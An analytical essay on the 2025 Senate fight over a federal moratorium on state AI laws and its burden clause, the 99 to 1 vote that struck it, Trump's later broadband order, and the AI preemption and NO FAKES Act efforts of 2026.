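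A ban on AI-generated child abuse images would be safer. Government Technology quotes Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, warning that the ten-year version would stop the state from enforcing its protections against "deepfake AI child pornography". Under the June 29 text, a state law banning all such images, however they were made, would face little risk. A separate offense for AI-generated images would be easier to challenge, because only people using AI could commit it. Prosecutors could answer that the ban restricts people and places no requirement on an AI system, and few judges seem likely to call the burden undue.

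Still, the House bill would have spared prosecutors the argument, because it exempted criminal penalties outright. That would have helped Tennessee too, since violating the ELVIS Act is also a misdemeanor, according to Alston & Bird. The June 29 text was more useful in civil lawsuits, because it at least gave a victim's lawyer a list of protected subjects to cite, which the House bill lacked.

A facial recognition law would be at greater risk. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get a person's consent before scanning their face. Modern face-matching software relies on machine learning, so a company could argue that nearly all of the law's burden falls on AI. Illinois could reply that its law also covers fingerprints and protects privacy regardless of the technology. But privacy was not among the subjects the deal named, even though Cruz's committee had listed it as safe two days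 earlier. The list was not exhaustive, so the omission would not settle the case. Bullock and Arnold were probably right that the burden clause made facial recognition and data protection laws more likely to lose their exemption.

In the last case, parents sue a chatbot maker, alleging that its negligence harmed their child. The company would first have to show that the moratorium applied, because the moratorium forbade states to "enforce" laws and the parents are not the state. The drafters seem to have had private suits in mind. They counted "civil liability" as a requirement on AI and listed common law among the exemptions, which would have been unnecessary if the moratorium covered only government enforcement.

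The company could then invoke the burden clause, which covers common law on either reading of the comma because common law comes immediately before it. The parents would still have the stronger argument, because negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care and does not single out AI. The company would have a better chance if it argued that a particular duty, such as monitoring conversations for signs of suicidal thinking, was an undue burden. Cantwell expected social media companies to try a similar argument in lawsuits already under way, including one in which families allege that TikTok's algorithm repeatedly showed a young girl videos that promoted anorexia.

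### Why some opponents thought the deal was worse

The AFL-CIO, the largest US labor federation, called the deal "dangerously worse than the original version" in a statement quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. Its main objection was the deal's effect on common law. The federation acknowledged that the deal would expose workers to AI abuses for five years instead of ten, but feared that companies could use the burden clause in that time against claims of fraud, invasion of privacy and negligence.

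This objection is fair if the deal is compared with the June 5 draft. Under the deal, someone harmed in the second year would face a defense that the draft did not mention, although someone harmed in the seventh year would be better off. The AFL-CIO probably exaggerated how often the defense would succeed. If the clause was already in the ten-year bill before June 29, as Orrick's quotation may indicate, the deal did not make that bill worse in this respect.

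Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) described the change as a ban on any state law that "disproportionately burdens" AI systems, a phrase that does not appear in the provision. The burden clause limited an exemption that laws not regulating AI would never have needed. For laws that did regulate AI, though, the paper's description differs little in practice from the clause's effect.

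Groups representing the people Blackburn wanted to help were also unhappy with the deal. The coalition's signers included the child protection group Thorn, the Music Artists Coalition and the Society of Composers & Lyricists. Songwriters of North America said its members would lack adequate recourse if someone exploited their work or likeness. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, complained that the senators had written the new language "without our input".

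### Who would have had to prove it

The text assigns no burden of proof, but the coalition also told senators that it "requires states to prove" that their laws place no undue burden on AI, and Cantwell said that parents, school districts and consumers would have to prove it too.

A court would have had to decide which side must prove whether the burden clause applied, and it could have ruled either way. A company that says federal law overrides a state law ordinarily has to prove that it does. But courts often expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies, and the moratorium began with the words "Except as provided in paragraph (2)", which is the paragraph containing the burden clause. The drafters, however, labeled that paragraph a "rule of construction", which sounds more like an instruction to judges about what the moratorium means than something for a state to prove.

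The text required a state that took the new money to certify in its initial, semiannual and final broadband reports that it was complying with the pause. Tennessee would have had to decide whether the ELVIS Act passed the burden test, quite possibly before any court had explained the test, and a wrong answer could have put its broadband grant at risk. A cautious state might have stopped enforcing a law that a court would have let it keep.

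## Why the deal collapsed, and what the 99 to 1 vote decided

By Monday night, a day after announcing the deal, Blackburn had abandoned it and joined Cantwell in trying to remove the moratorium altogether.

### Blackburn's withdrawal

Most of Monday's criticism was about the burden clause, but some groups would have objected to almost any wording. Public Citizen complained in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) that the new language "fixes nothing", because Congress was still trying to preempt the states. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted states to stay free to regulate self-driving cars while there were no federal rules, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought lawsuits over the clause might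 create a different patchwork of state rules.

Blackburn backed out less than 24 hours after making the deal, Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. In a statement to Axios, she thanked Cruz but called the language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and an online privacy framework. When asked whether the two senators were still negotiating, her spokesperson said Blackburn now supported removing the provision.

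The best explanation for Blackburn's reversal is that groups representing the children and musicians she had bargained for rejected the text on Monday. The missing federal laws cannot explain it, because Congress had not passed them on Sunday either, and she had made much the same argument at the hearing in May. Cruz gave the same explanation more bluntly when he told the Senate that "outside interests opposed that deal". He and Blackburn mainly disagreed about whether those groups were right.

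### Whether the deal had the votes

Cruz also said the agreement could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). "Easily" is doubtful, because if every Democrat opposed the deal, it could pass with no more than three Republicans against it. Besides Hawley, Paul and Ron Johnson, Cruz had to worry about Susan Collins of Maine, who cosponsored the amendment to remove the moratorium. If those four had also opposed the five-year version, it would have failed 51 to 49 even with Blackburn's support.

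One of them might have accepted a shorter pause, though, and some opponents were nervous. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said afterward that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

Once Blackburn changed sides, Cruz had little chance, because five Republicans now seemed likely to vote with the Democrats, one more than they needed.

### The vote on July 1

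Cantwell and Ed Markey of Massachusetts had filed an amendment on Monday to strike the AI section. Blackburn then led an identical one with Cantwell, Markey and Collins, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The stated purpose of Blackburn's amendment was to strike the whole "section relating to support for artificial intelligence", according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), so it removed the new $500 million along with the pause.

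On the Senate floor, Blackburn said there were "problems with the language" of the compromise. She also said, "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," and listed bills that senators had failed to pass, including the NO FAKES Act, her own bill on digital imitations of people's voices and faces. She said states had acted instead.

Cruz withdrew the compromise amendment. He told senators that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before. He blamed its failure on those who "hated the moratorium", including China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader. Brown and O'Brien noted that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed it.

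Cruz then tried to avoid a count by suggesting that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, in which senators call out "aye" or "no" and the clerk does not record individual votes. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes The Hill's report that he acknowledged "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter". According to Axios, Blackburn asked for a recorded vote, which produced the 99 to 1 count.

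The vote, number 363 of the session, took place shortly after 4 a.m. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that senators had by then voted at least 45 times on the budget package, and that Blackburn's was the only amendment to pass.

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the provision. He had said on Sunday that his decision to retire gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit". He also opposed Trump's bill as a whole, so he was probably not voting to please the president, but neither fact explains why he wanted to keep this provision.

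The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 later that day (Morgan and Shepardson, 2025, *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*). The House could have tried to restore the moratorium, but some members, including Georgia Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene, said they would not support a final bill that contained it. The bill became law on July 4 without the moratorium.

### What the tally shows

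Markey treated the result as a verdict on preemption, which is a broader conclusion than the vote itself supports. The Seattle Medium's *Senate removes AI regulation moratorium* quotes him as saying the vote "sent a clear message that Congress will not sell out our kids".

Senators voted on the ten-year text, not on a five-year pause or the burden clause, because Cruz had withdrawn the compromise. The vote removed a section from a budget bill and left every senator free to support another preemption bill.

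The 99 votes also overstate how many senators opposed the moratorium. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, as did Grassley, who had leaned toward it; Lummis, who had expected to support it if the ELVIS Act was safe; and Moreno, who wanted a single national rule. Senators gain little by voting for a losing measure, especially one their own governor may have denounced in a letter. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes the defeat to a small group of Republican dissenters and united Democrats. Judging by senators' earlier public positions, that coalition would have had about 52 votes.

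Two of the amendment's sponsors left room for a federal law. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell said the result "allows us to work together nationally to provide a new federal framework", but she did not say whether that framework should override state laws. Blackburn's July 1 statement, in *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), repeated her call for "federally preemptive" laws on children's safety and privacy, protections she wanted Congress to write first.

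So the evidence from that night does not show that the Senate rejected preemption in general. The vote was still significant, because Republican leaders could not keep the moratorium in a bill that needed only a simple majority, even with support from the White House and much of the technology industry.

### Trump's order on broadband money

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that again used broadband money to discourage state AI laws. An Associated Press photograph in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) shows Cruz beside him at the signing. The order directed the Commerce Department to identify states with "onerous" AI laws and, as far as federal law allowed, make them ineligible for BEAD "non-deployment" funds, which are what remains after a state has paid for its broadband networks.

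Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) puts the delayed money at about $20 billion, roughly forty times the new $500 million Cruz had offered. This money comes from the original program, so a state with a law the department dislikes could lose funds under the order that it had been expecting since 2021. Utah could have protected itself under the June 29 text by turning down a small new grant.

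Cruz's bill set out, though badly, which laws a state could keep enforcing, while the order leaves the department to decide which laws are onerous. The order is also weaker than the bill because it does not forbid states to enforce anything. A company that a state sues under an AI law could not use the order as a defense, though it might have used subsection (q) that way.

MacDonough had told Cruz to keep his condition away from the original BEAD money, but her advice covered only what could go into a reconciliation bill. Trump's legal risk comes from the BEAD statute instead. A state could argue that Congress never made AI laws a ground for withholding these funds, and that the Senate had just voted down a much smaller version of the idea. The state would still face the unfavorable standard of review that applies to other BEAD decisions.

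NTIA has been slow to settle what states can do with the money. Its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee on June 30, 2026, that guidance would come "this summer". Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that the agency had issued a new policy notice by early September, but that more guidance was not coming soon. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that states were still waiting at the end of that month to learn how they could use all their funds. The delay has held up states generally, so it is not evidence that the AI condition is working.

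The wider fear about conditions on broadband funding has also persisted. Advocacy groups urged California to refuse $1.4 billion because they thought accepting it would preempt state regulations, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

The order did not stop states from passing AI laws. Six months later, Levy found that states were increasingly active on chatbots for children, AI in the workplace and the prevention of AI-caused catastrophes. Legislators had given up some broader bills, but Levy attributed that to governors who thought they were too hard on the industry.

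### Preemption bills in 2026

Obernolte returned to preemption in June 2026, this time with a Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Their draft, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would preempt state laws "related to AI development" (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026) and require audits of leading AI companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

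The new draft combined a freeze on state laws with national rules, which partly addresses the complaint that Congress was offering nothing in return. Its scope also looks narrower than the 2025 texts' scope. The ELVIS Act might have less need for an exemption, because a ban on releasing a fake song is not obviously a law about AI development, though the act's provision on cloning tools would be a harder case.

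In the Senate, John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, spent the late summer negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. According to a Reuters account relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent such risks, let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text by September 14, so there was no public wording on generally applicable laws to compare with the burden clause.

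All three negotiators had voted to strike the moratorium in 2025, but they, at least, were not rejecting preemption itself.

But they have not shown that a majority would support it. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on September 29 that the negotiations were at a standstill. Cruz said any committee action would have to wait for the session after the November election. The dispute Stan describes was over who should test models for safety, so the deadlock is weak evidence of whether senators would accept preemption as part of a larger bargain.

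### The NO FAKES Act

Blackburn's own bill, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, is a more direct test of what she meant by preemptive legislation. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in June. Its 16 sponsors, eight from each party, include Klobuchar and Tillis.

The bill would give everyone a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. A person who knowingly released an unauthorized replica could be liable, and so could the supplier of a tool "primarily designed" to copy a specific person without permission. The provision on tools closely resembles the one in Tennessee's ELVIS Act, but the federal right would cover only "computer-generated, highly realistic" imitations, while the Tennessee law also covers ordinary photographs and human soundalikes. The bill has exceptions for news, documentaries and parody, and it would protect many online services that remove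 a replica after being notified.

An earlier version, introduced in April 2025, would have preempted state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films. It exempted state laws that existed on January 2, 2025, which would have preserved Tennessee's ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, while blocking many similar laws that states passed later. If Congress enacts the 2026 bill with the same cutoff, Tennessee will keep its law and other states will mostly have to rely on the federal one.

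That arrangement is close to the exemption for existing state AI laws that Blackburn privately sought from Cruz before the deal, but it would also give singers in states without such a law a federal right in exchange.

### Cruz, Cantwell and Blackburn in late 2026

Cruz still wants to override state laws. He said this fall that a federal standard would need to "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), though he now also sees a role for "independent judges" in AI safety.

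Cantwell, who was not part of the negotiations with Thune, published her own framework on October 7. It calls for federal safety standards, continuous testing by the government and outside groups, and mandatory reports of serious failures. She has not yet turned it into a bill.

Her position will soon be stronger, because Democrats won control of Congress in November and she is in line to chair the committee that Cruz now leads. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that the party plans bills on independent testing and companies' liability for harm. But Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

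Blackburn is Tennessee's governor-elect, West reports in *Gov.-elect Blackburn addresses first legislative priorities for 2027*. She is leaving the Senate to lead a state whose AI laws a future federal bill might preempt.
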